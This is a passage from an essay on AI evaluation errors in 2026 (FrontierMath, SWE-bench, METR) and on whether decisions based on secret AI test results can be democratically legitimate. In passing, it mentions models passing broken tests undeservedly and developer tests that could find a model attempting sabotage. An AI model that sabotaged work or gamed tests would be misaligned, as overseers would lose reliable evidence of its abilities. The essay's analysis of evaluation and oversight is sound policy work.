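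Albright took part in the dispute and relies heavily on unnamed officials, but the commission reached the same view of the tubes. Outside checking exposed the disagreement within two weeks but didn't settle it before Congress voted, mainly because the technical details stayed secret. The most useful detail was that the tubes matched the rocket. Publishing this would probably have done little harm, because Iraq already knew the dimensions of both and US officials had announced that they knew about the tubes.

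### Errors in AI evaluations

AI evaluations also contain errors, and some of the corrections in 2026 were large. The corrected evaluations test general abilities, such as mathematics and programming, but evaluations of dangerous abilities use similar methods, and OpenAI uses coding results in safety decisions.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, maintains FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In May 2026, its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In that June's new version, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, or 42% of the original set in total, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that every model's score rose, though the rankings stayed similar. The errors had therefore made models look worse at mathematics than they were.

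The public played little part in this correction, because Epoch has published only 12 of the problems. OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, was well qualified to check the problems and could read most of them, but its access didn't prevent the errors. Epoch completed the first 300 problems in February 2025, according to the reference site systems-analysis.ru, so many of the errors probably lasted more than a year.

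Keeping problems secret also has a legitimate purpose: to stop developers from training models on the answers. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* shows how withholding problems can also help check whether a developer's access to the rest has raised its model's scores. Epoch withheld some problems and solutions from OpenAI, and compared how OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored on the withheld part and on the rest. On the easier tiers, the model scored 42% on the withheld part and 52% on the rest. On the hardest tier, it scored 55% and 25%, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant, so there was no clear sign that OpenAI's access had raised the scores.

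OpenAI itself audited two sets of programming tasks in which a model changes a piece of software and hidden tests check whether the change works. It had published one of them, SWE-bench Verified, in 2024 after trying to remove faulty tasks from an older set. It withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). OpenAI had examined the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of these had tests that rejected correct answers, so at least 16% of the whole set was faulty. The set was also public, and material from it had entered models' training data, which can make a model look better than it is.

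OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-Bench Pro, which it had not created, but soon found similar problems there. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes OpenAI's audit of the 731 public tasks, in which AI agents and experienced engineers separately reviewed the suspicious ones. The process using agents found 200 broken tasks, and the engineers found 249. Some tests rejected correct work, and others let incomplete work pass. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation.

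The best models had passed 80.3% of these tasks. If 30% of the tasks were broken, at most 70 percentage points of that score could have come from working tasks, so at least 10 points came from broken ones. Some of those passes were probably undeserved.

METR found a smaller error in its time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures. An unnecessary term in the calculation had made the curves too shallow (METR, 2026), so the strongest models looked more capable than they were. When METR fixed this in March, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%.

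This correction was small compared with METR's own margin of error, which is often a factor of two in either direction. For Claude Opus 4.6, the estimate is about 12 hours with all the tasks, but only about seven hours with the roughly 85% that METR keeps private. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on the public tasks. METR attributes the gap mostly to a few tasks of a kind that the model is especially good at.

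METR announced the mistake without saying who first noticed it. Outsiders had already used its published results to criticise how it fitted the curve. *How to game the METR plot* points out that an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded on almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet METR put its horizon at 59 minutes. Another outsider had tried a different curve, which METR then tested alongside its own alternatives. Barry, a statistician who does some work with METR, has welcomed such attempts.

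| Measure | Who reported the error | What outsiders could read | Effect on models' apparent ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Epoch, its author | 12 problems | Too low |
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI, its publisher | The tasks | Too low from faulty tests, too high from leaked answers |
| SWE-Bench Pro | OpenAI, an outside user | 731 public tasks | Errors in both directions |
| Time horizons | METR, its author | The results and about 15% of the tasks | Too high for the strongest models |

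These cases are strong evidence that serious errors get past competent evaluators, but weaker evidence that the public finds them. Public access clearly mattered for SWE-Bench Pro, because OpenAI could audit tasks that someone else had written. In the other cases, the authors or publishers chose to announce the errors themselves, which the owner of a secret test would not have to do. If officials had used a secret test with errors in 42% of its questions, they could have corrected it without telling the public that earlier results were unreliable.

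### Who looks for which errors

People look harder for errors that work against them. A developer wants a high score on a programming benchmark, so it has good reason to look for tests that reject correct answers. On a benchmark of whether a model can help make a weapon, the same kind of fault makes the model look safer, so the developer gains nothing by finding it. In the SWE-bench Verified audit, for example, OpenAI examined the tasks that models often failed, where it was likely to find errors that made models look worse. It sensibly wanted to learn whether the models or the tasks were at fault, but an audit designed this way would miss most undeserved passes.

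Errors that overstate a risk reduce developers' sales and delay useful products, so developers will look for them. So will people who think the danger of AI is exaggerated. Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, for example, argues that METR uses unrealistic tasks and too small a sample of people. A sceptic's motive doesn't make the criticism wrong, and METR's March correction did lower the estimates for the strongest models.

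Errors that understate a risk matter most to the people an accident or attack would harm, such as hospital patients, and to the safety groups and insurers that take an interest in them. Patients can't check a cyber evaluation, so they depend on independent scientists, who are seldom admitted to restricted briefings. So when a developer keeps its full results secret, most of the people with a reason to look for understated risks can't see those results.

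Government agencies can underestimate a threat or overestimate it. The CIA was looking for signs that it had underestimated Iraq again, and did too little to test whether it was overestimating it. An agency that had recently delayed a harmless AI model might underestimate the risks of the next one. It therefore helps to include reviewers who would be embarrassed by different errors.

### When closed review can work

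The United States has two laboratories that design nuclear weapons, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, and they have been rivals since 1952. Most of their work is too dangerous to publish. The country has not carried out an explosive nuclear test since 1992, so the laboratories have to use calculations and smaller experiments to judge whether old warheads still work. US law requires their directors to assess the warheads every year and to use "red teams", which include experts from other weapons laboratories, to challenge the assessments.

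This arrangement provides much of the scrutiny that publication would. Each laboratory has its own designers and computer programs, so it can repeat a calculation with different assumptions. It also gains prestige by finding a rival's mistake. The reviewers are few but skilled. If each has an independent 40% chance of spotting a flaw, at least one of four reviewers will find it 87% of the time.

Outsiders can't easily tell how well this works, because the record of errors found and missed is mostly secret too. Rivalry between the laboratories is a good check on calculations but a poor one on assumptions that benefit both. For example, both depend on the nuclear weapons budget, so neither has much reason to question whether the country needs a new warhead.

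The CIA and the Energy Department were also rivals over the tubes. Their rivalry brought out the right arguments, but the CIA could ignore those arguments. In January 2003 it sent an analyst to brief the IAEA and, according to Albright, rejected the Energy Department's corrections to his presentation. One table compared the tubes with old centrifuges but left out the rocket that matched them exactly. Closed review therefore needs a rule that the author must answer an objection on its merits and cannot outvote or omit it.

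### Outside validation of the classified AI benchmark

The Federation of American Scientists proposal would use federally funded research centres as outside assessors to catch errors in the classified benchmark and in the NSA's decisions based on it. Candidates include centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses, two nonprofits that work for the government.

The 2026 corrections are a good reason for some check of this kind. Suppose a model can carry out 70% of the attacks in the benchmark, but 30% of the tasks wrongly reject successful attacks. If the faulty tasks are no harder or easier than the rest, the model will score only 49%. If the threshold were 60%, officials would conclude that it was not a covered frontier model, and it could go on sale without the government getting early access. A research centre could find such faults by reading the tasks, solving them itself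 and examining the model's failed attempts.

Successful attempts need examining too, because a harmless model could cross the threshold if the tests are weak. A developer would have a strong reason to look for such errors but couldn't find them without access to the classified tests.

However, adding a single centre would not create the rivalry that exists between the weapons laboratories. The centres already work with the agencies responsible for the benchmark, so they are more likely to share those agencies' assumptions. In the earlier arithmetic, 10 such reviewers would have a 20% chance of finding a flaw instead of 40%.

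Two centres working separately would be a better check, especially if one tried to show that the benchmark overstates models' abilities and the other tried to show that it understates them. At least one should also write tests of its own. If a model did badly on the NSA's tests and well on that centre's, officials would know something was wrong, even before anyone found the fault.

The agencies could still overrule the centres, as most of the intelligence agencies overruled the Energy Department. Congress could make this harder by requiring the NSA to answer each serious objection in writing and send both documents to the intelligence committees. The centres could also publish how many tasks they checked, how many they corrected, and whether the errors mostly raised or lowered models' scores. Epoch published figures like these for FrontierMath while keeping nearly all of its problems secret.

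## Whether citizens can accept decisions based on evidence they cannot see

Some political theorists would object to decisions based on restricted AI findings even if the findings contained no errors. They argue that anyone who makes a binding decision owes the people it binds reasons they can assess, and that people can't assess evidence withheld from them. If both claims are true, a decision based on restricted evidence lacks full legitimacy, which here means the right to expect acceptance even from people who disagree with it. A post on the Blog of the APA (2026), a philosophy site, adds that secrecy prevents citizens from acting as "co-authors" of the policies they live under.

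### Reasons that people can assess

Kant gave an early version of the demand for public reasons in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). In the translation used by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, actions that affect other people's rights are wrong "if their maxim is incompatible with publicity", where a maxim is the principle behind an action. An official can pass this test without publishing anything, because the principle only has to be one that would still work if it were public. The test therefore allows protective redactions but rules out self-serving ones. A developer could openly adopt the principle "we withhold DNA sequences that would help someone make a weapon", because it works just as well when everyone knows it, but the principle "we withhold results that would cost us sales" works badly once customers know it.

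The philosopher John Rawls held that citizens should justify policies to each other by appealing to "ascertainable evidence and facts open to public view". In *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*, the political theorist Rahul Sagar (2007) uses this passage to argue that people can't take an equal part in a debate if only some of them have the evidence.

Most people never read the evidence even when they can, and hardly anyone visits the reading rooms for chemical plant files. Sagar answers that democracy doesn't require people to form independent opinions, only that nobody prevents them from doing so. Someone who never looks at the data from a drug trial still benefits if independent researchers can. The demand for assessable reasons is therefore most convincing when it requires only that some people outside the decision-maker's control can check the evidence. A restricted tier could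 meet this demand, but only if it includes such people and lets them say publicly what they think.

### Evidence that officials cite but do not show

People clearly can't assess withheld evidence when all they have is an official's assurance. After the press revealed the NSA surveillance programme that had troubled Senator Rockefeller, Attorney General Alberto Gonzales said it had been "extremely helpful in protecting America" from terrorist attacks. He added that he could give no public examples because the programme was highly classified, so his listeners could not tell how many attacks, if any, it had stopped.

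Sagar thinks a public that accepts state secrecy can't consistently ignore every claim whose evidence it can't see, because it accepts secrecy on the assumption that some important information has to stay hidden. But if citizens always believe such claims, officials can use them to justify almost anything. Sagar concludes that citizens need either the evidence itself or good reason to trust that officials have withheld it fairly.

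People can also give a claim some weight without fully believing it, and a detailed summary helps them decide how much. In the earlier infusion pump example, a reader could use the number of attempts to work out how uncertain the success rate is, but couldn't check how realistic the test was. The premise is therefore only partly true of a good summary, and how far it is true depends on what the author included.

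### Secrecy that the public has debated

Citizens might also agree to let officials keep some evidence secret. In *Democracy and Disagreement* (1996), the political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson set out a publicity principle that requires officials to give public reasons for what they do. It allows a government to hide the details of a policy, but not the policy itself or the fact that it is hiding details. Citizens must be able to decide in advance whether the policy is justified and to review the details afterwards. For example, the police can use unmarked cars and keep their locations secret, as long as people know about the cars and can argue about whether to allow them.

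Thompson developed this idea in "Democratic Secrecy" (1999). Some policies that citizens want would fail if everyone knew the details, so he sees a conflict within democracy itself, not only between democracy and security. Officials also can't ask for consent to a particular secret without revealing it, a problem Thompson compares to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. He proposes that the public instead debate the rules of secrecy, which cover what kinds of information officials may withhold, for how long and under whose supervision.

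*Deep Secrecy*, by the legal scholar David Pozen (2010), describes this as consent spread over time. A legislature might approve secrecy rules one year, officials might withhold a finding under those rules the next, and voters might judge that decision when the finding comes out the year after. If officials apply the rules faithfully and face a later review, Pozen regards the arrangement as a victory for democracy and not just a concession to necessity.

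California's SB 53 meets the early parts of this standard fairly well. Legislators debated the grounds for redaction in public, and developers have to mark what they remove. But the later review may never happen, because nobody has to read or publish the removed text that developers keep.

Officials sometimes skip the debate and claim that an emergency made secrecy necessary. Mokrosinska, in *Necessary but Illegitimate*, argues that necessity alone does not make secrecy legitimate. This seems right, because urgency may excuse an official's action without showing that the public gave the official authority to take it. *Democratic Authority and State Secrecy* starts from the idea that political authority can give people reason to accept a decision because of who made it, whatever it contains. On that view, citizens could accept a decision without seeing the evidence, but they would still need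 to know who made it and under what rules, which is what Thompson wants the public to debate.

Sagar doubts that publicity about the policy is enough. Explaining why something is secret can give part of it away, and the officials who hold the secret also judge how much they can safely explain. He expects them to offer only very general reasons. His example is the total budget of the US intelligence agencies, which governments had refused to publish for decades. William Colby, a former CIA director, had told Congress that publishing a single figure would soon lead to a detailed description of the agencies' activities. Congress ordered publication of the total in 2007, the year of Sagar's article, and the government has released it every year since while keeping most of the detail secret. Colby's fear seems to have been exaggerated. Explaining what is secret is usually even less risky in AI,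 since a developer can announce that it withholds methods for defeating DNA screening without helping anyone to defeat it.

### Secrets that the public knows about

Thompson's solution works only if people know roughly what officials are hiding. Pozen calls a secret shallow if ordinary citizens know that information is being withheld and can partly guess what it is. A secret is deep if a small group of similar officials hides its existence, so that nobody else can ask about it or influence what they do with it. Most secrets fall in between, and Pozen places each one by how many people know it exists, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and when they find out. The table applies these measures to three kinds of AI secret.

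| Measure | Marked redaction | Unpublished federal testing framework | Undisclosed finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many know it exists | Every reader of the report | Anyone who follows the news | A few staff |
| What sorts of people | Public, officials and rivals | Public, Congress and companies | Mostly employees of one developer |
| How much outsiders know | Its position and usually a reason | Its title, date and length, and the order behind it | At most, that the developer runs such tests |
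| When they find out | On publication | Around the time officials finished it | Possibly never |

A marked redaction is the shallowest of the three because readers know something was withheld. They can ask about it, demand an outside review or trust the report less, which they can't do when they don't know a finding exists. For example, the public knows about the gap in Anthropic's search for harmful training tasks only because METR mentioned it.

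A developer's test results can arguably be a deep secret even if everyone knows that it tests for dangerous behaviour, though the developer might disagree. Pozen discusses a similar difficulty with the atomic bomb. Americans in the Second World War knew that their government was developing weapons, but hardly any of them could have anticipated a nuclear one. Whether the bomb was a deep secret therefore depends on whether one describes it as a weapon or as a nuclear weapon. The narrower description seems better for democratic purposes, because people can't object to something they have no reason to imagine. Similarly, people who know only that a developer tests for sabotage wouldn't expect to hear that a model attempted it.

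Deep secrecy also undermines the claim that the public would have agreed. Pozen points out that an official who sincerely believes this could test the belief only by telling more people, which would make the secret shallower. Late disclosure doesn't help much. If the CIA plotted to kill a foreign leader and announced it immediately afterwards, Pozen would still call the plot a deep secret, since no outsider could have influenced it. The public is in a similar position when a developer publishes an alarming result the day after releasing a model.

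Some deep secrets are harmless or justified for a short time, such as the flaw in the infusion pump before its manufacturer can repair it. The National Security Archive's *What is Deep Secrecy* (2010) summarises Pozen's remedies as general disclosure of secret activities and oversight between agencies and branches of government. Officials could say that a model had found serious flaws in medical equipment and name the type of equipment later.

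The federal testing framework is a shallow secret, since citizens know that it exists, but it is still hard to defend. Pozen doubts that any secret rules can be very deep secrets, because officials have to tell the people who apply them. But this framework probably contains the procedure for deciding what else stays secret and who may see it. Without seeing that procedure, citizens can't hold the debate that Thompson thinks would justify the other secrets. Manes (2018), in *Secret Law*, proposes a statute to limit the use of unpublished law, and a "clear statement rule" under which courts would not let officials keep law secret unless Congress had plainly allowed it. The framework is voluntary and may not count as law, although companies that want to stay on good terms with the government will probably treat it as law.

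### Trusting the people who see the secrets

If citizens can't see the evidence, they can appoint overseers who can. Sagar argues that this doesn't solve the problem, because citizens then have to trust overseers whose work they also can't see. Members of a secret committee normally can't tell the public about wrongdoing they discover, as ordinary legislators can, so the committee has to decide as a group what to release. A majority from the president's party may protect the president, while a majority from the other party may release whatever is most embarrassing.

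Sagar (2013), in *Secrets and Leaks*, gives three reasons to doubt an independent court or panel of experts, even though one might seem less partisan. Such a body may lack the political knowledge to tell a cover-up from delicate diplomacy. It also has to weigh the harm of disclosure against the value of public participation, and there is no objective method for this. Finally, its power makes it worth capturing, and outsiders who can't read its reasoning can't tell whether someone has captured it. Sagar cites the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approved NSA surveillance in secret. When Edward Snowden revealed some of the operations in 2013, many people began to question the court as well as the agency.

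The doubt about political knowledge is weaker for AI, because a biologist can usually judge whether a passage would help someone make a pathogen without knowing anything about diplomacy. The other two doubts apply fully. A reviewer who cares most about security and one who cares most about open debate could agree on how dangerous a passage is and still disagree about whether to publish it.

Sagar's argument shows that no secret overseer can give citizens certainty, but some overseers still deserve more trust than others. Two reviewers with opposed interests are harder to capture than one, and reviewers who must eventually publish their reasons are easier to trust. Sagar says that secret oversight may sometimes work well, and part of his complaint is that citizens won't know when it does.

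Sagar finds that democracies have in practice depended on leaks to the press, which don't require the executive to act in good faith. But a state can't authorise some officials to leak what it authorises others to classify. Reporters are also unelected, and readers can't check anonymous sources. His example is Judith Miller of the *New York Times*, whose anonymously sourced reports on Iraqi weapons helped make the case for war.

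The contradiction that Sagar identifies largely disappears when the secrets belong to a company, because a legislature can protect employees who reveal them without undermining its own classification system. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommends whistleblower protections and outside evaluation as part of a "trust but verify" approach, and SB 53 protects some staff who disclose information to the Attorney General. But these protections don't help with government secrets, such as the classified cyber benchmark.

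### What closed debate gains and loses

Secrecy can improve the discussion among the people allowed in. Pozen notes that officials who expect privacy may find it easier to take risks, consult experts and change their minds. In "Behind Closed Doors" (2004), the political theorist Simone Chambers argues that people who speak before an audience are tempted to flatter it and protect their image. In private they can admit doubts and follow an argument to an unwelcome conclusion, but she warns that they no longer have to find reasons that the wider public could accept.

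Suppose a developer, an intelligence officer and a Treasury official meet privately to discuss a risky model. The developer may admit that the model's safeguards are poor, which it would be reluctant to say in public. But all three may also agree that the model must be released soon because a foreign rival is close behind. Nobody in the room represents hospital patients, whereas at a public meeting patients might ask why they should bear the risk of that race, and someone would have to answer them.

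*Secret Government* (2021) defends closed debate among legislators, but only if there are outside mechanisms to hold them accountable and the participants are chosen in a particular way. Chambers told IVN, an American political news site, that participants must be prepared to give "reasons and justifications" for deliberating behind closed doors. Officials could meet this demand by publishing their decision, the arguments on each side and the reason for meeting in secret, without saying who made which argument. This would preserve most of the candour and force participants to consider how their reasons would look to outsiders.

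### Whether to delay a model's release

Suppose a new model can help attackers break into hospital networks, and officials have to decide whether to ask its developer for a three-month delay to improve the safeguards. The full finding describes working attacks, so the public has only a summary.

Voters can judge a good deal from the summary. How much danger to accept in return for using the model sooner is a question of values, and so is whether it is fair for the developer to earn the profits while patients bear much of the risk. Security experts have no special authority on either question. Voters can also form a view about whether the company, the NSA or an elected official should decide, since that depends mostly on how those institutions work.

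A person needs the full version to judge how likely an attack is, because that judgement depends on how realistic the tests were, how much skill an attacker would need and whether hospitals' defences would stop the attack. They may also need it to judge how much safer the model would be after three months.

A simple calculation connects the values to the facts. Let p be the probability that an immediate release leads to a serious attack, and s the share of that probability that a delay would remove. If H is the harm from an attack and C is the cost of the delay, both in dollars, the delay is worthwhile when

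p × s × H > C, or p > C ÷ (s × H).

Suppose the delay would cost $200 million in lost benefits and would remove the whole risk, so s is 1. A cautious voter values the harm from an attack, including deaths, at $100 billion, and therefore wants a delay if p is above 0.2%. A less cautious voter values it at $10 billion and wants a delay only if p is above 2%.

If the summary describes the risk only as "serious", neither voter can apply this rule. If it gives a range for p of 0.5% to 4%, the cautious voter can support a delay without seeing more, because every value in the range is high enough. The less cautious voter still can't decide, and the secret evidence might help. But if the delay would remove only half the risk, the thresholds double to 0.4% and 4%. Both voters can then decide from the summary, and they disagree. The full version could settle their dispute only by showing that the range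 was wrong, so an official who claimed that secret evidence had settled it would be presenting a value judgment as a fact. Some people would probably believe the claim, since experiments suggest that secrecy can make information seem more reliable.

The range is useful only if voters can trust it, and for that they depend on people who have read the full version. Even those readers may disagree, since Bommasani and colleagues note that experts disagree about the probability of severe harm from AI. A summary should therefore give the spread of the readers' estimates as well as their average.

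Values and facts are also harder to separate than the formula suggests. The political scientist Bruce Russett argued that citizens know enough to set the basic principles of security policy even if they can't judge a particular weapon. Sagar replies with the example of a citizen who prefers to settle a dispute over a natural resource peacefully, but would accept force if negotiation yielded little or nothing. Her view depends on what negotiation can achieve, which the government may keep secret. In the same way, a voter might support a delay but change her mind if she learned that an equally capable model was already on sale. The summary therefore needs to describe the alternatives to a delay as well as the danger.

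Officials can't easily avoid this debate by guessing what the public would want. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians in which 48% were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38% were optimistic or excited. The survey didn't ask about delaying a release, but opinion this divided gives officials little reason to assume everyone would share the same threshold. Sagar warns that officials who are convinced they are right will almost always conclude that the public would agree with them.

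### The defence from representation

Defenders of restricted evidence can reply that citizens rarely decide such questions themselves, but elect representatives who can read the full evidence and decide for them. Voters don't read most of the evidence behind a budget either, and few people think this makes budgets illegitimate.

Pozen's account strengthens this defence. No group of officials represents the whole public perfectly, so a secret becomes more democratic as more kinds of representative learn about it. If the CIA tells Justice Department lawyers about an assassination plot, the lawyers can check it against laws that elected officials passed in public. Members of Congress would add more independent views. The plot could still be wrong, but it would no longer depend on the judgment of one small group.

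This defence fails if the representatives don't see the evidence. Most members of the Senate Intelligence Committee learned about the NSA's surveillance programme from the press. One of them, Ron Wyden, reportedly said, "What do I know? I'm only on the Intelligence Committee." Rockefeller had heard of the programme but couldn't get the advice he needed to evaluate it. Judges often don't provide the missing scrutiny either. Sagar quotes a federal appeals court that found it "unwise to undertake searching judicial review" of the government's predictions of harm from disclosure.

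Voters can hold a president to account only for what they know about, and rival candidates can't criticise a decision they haven't heard of. If the president's officials make a decision, hold the evidence and choose who else sees it, the next election gives voters very little control over that decision. This weakens the possible defence that an elected president represents the public even if Congress knows nothing.

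### Executive Order 14409

Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, makes a similar criticism of the government's secret testing scheme. The order lets an intelligence agency with a culture of secrecy make the final judgment. It requires no report to Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes. Hickok contrasts this with drug approval and vehicle safety regulation, where the government publishes at least some of its criteria or keeps records that outsiders can eventually review.

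This criticism is well founded. Hickok adds that, within days of the order, news outlets reported that the administration had asked CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing unit, to stop publishing its assessments of models. If so, the public lost a source of evidence just as the new scheme began.

The best defense of the order starts with the security reasons for keeping the benchmark secret, which Hickok accepts. A defender could add that the president published the order, so everyone can read who applies the benchmark and how long a review may last. Congress can also change or end the scheme. On this view, the order is close to what Gutmann and Thompson recommend, a public policy with secret details.

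This is a good defence of keeping the test questions secret, but it doesn't justify the rest of the secrecy. The president adopted the policy without a vote in Congress, so publication came before any debate. The framework, which is part of the policy, remains secret. Most importantly, the order doesn't provide for later review, which Gutmann and Thompson require and Pozen's argument from consent also depends on.

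The government could supply much of that review without weakening the benchmark. An unclassified annual report to Congress could state how many models the NSA had assessed, how many crossed the threshold and how often officials asked a developer to wait. Because there are so few frontier developers, readers might work out which models had crossed the threshold. But they would learn only that a publicly available commercial model had serious cyber capabilities, which hospitals and other possible targets have good reason to know.
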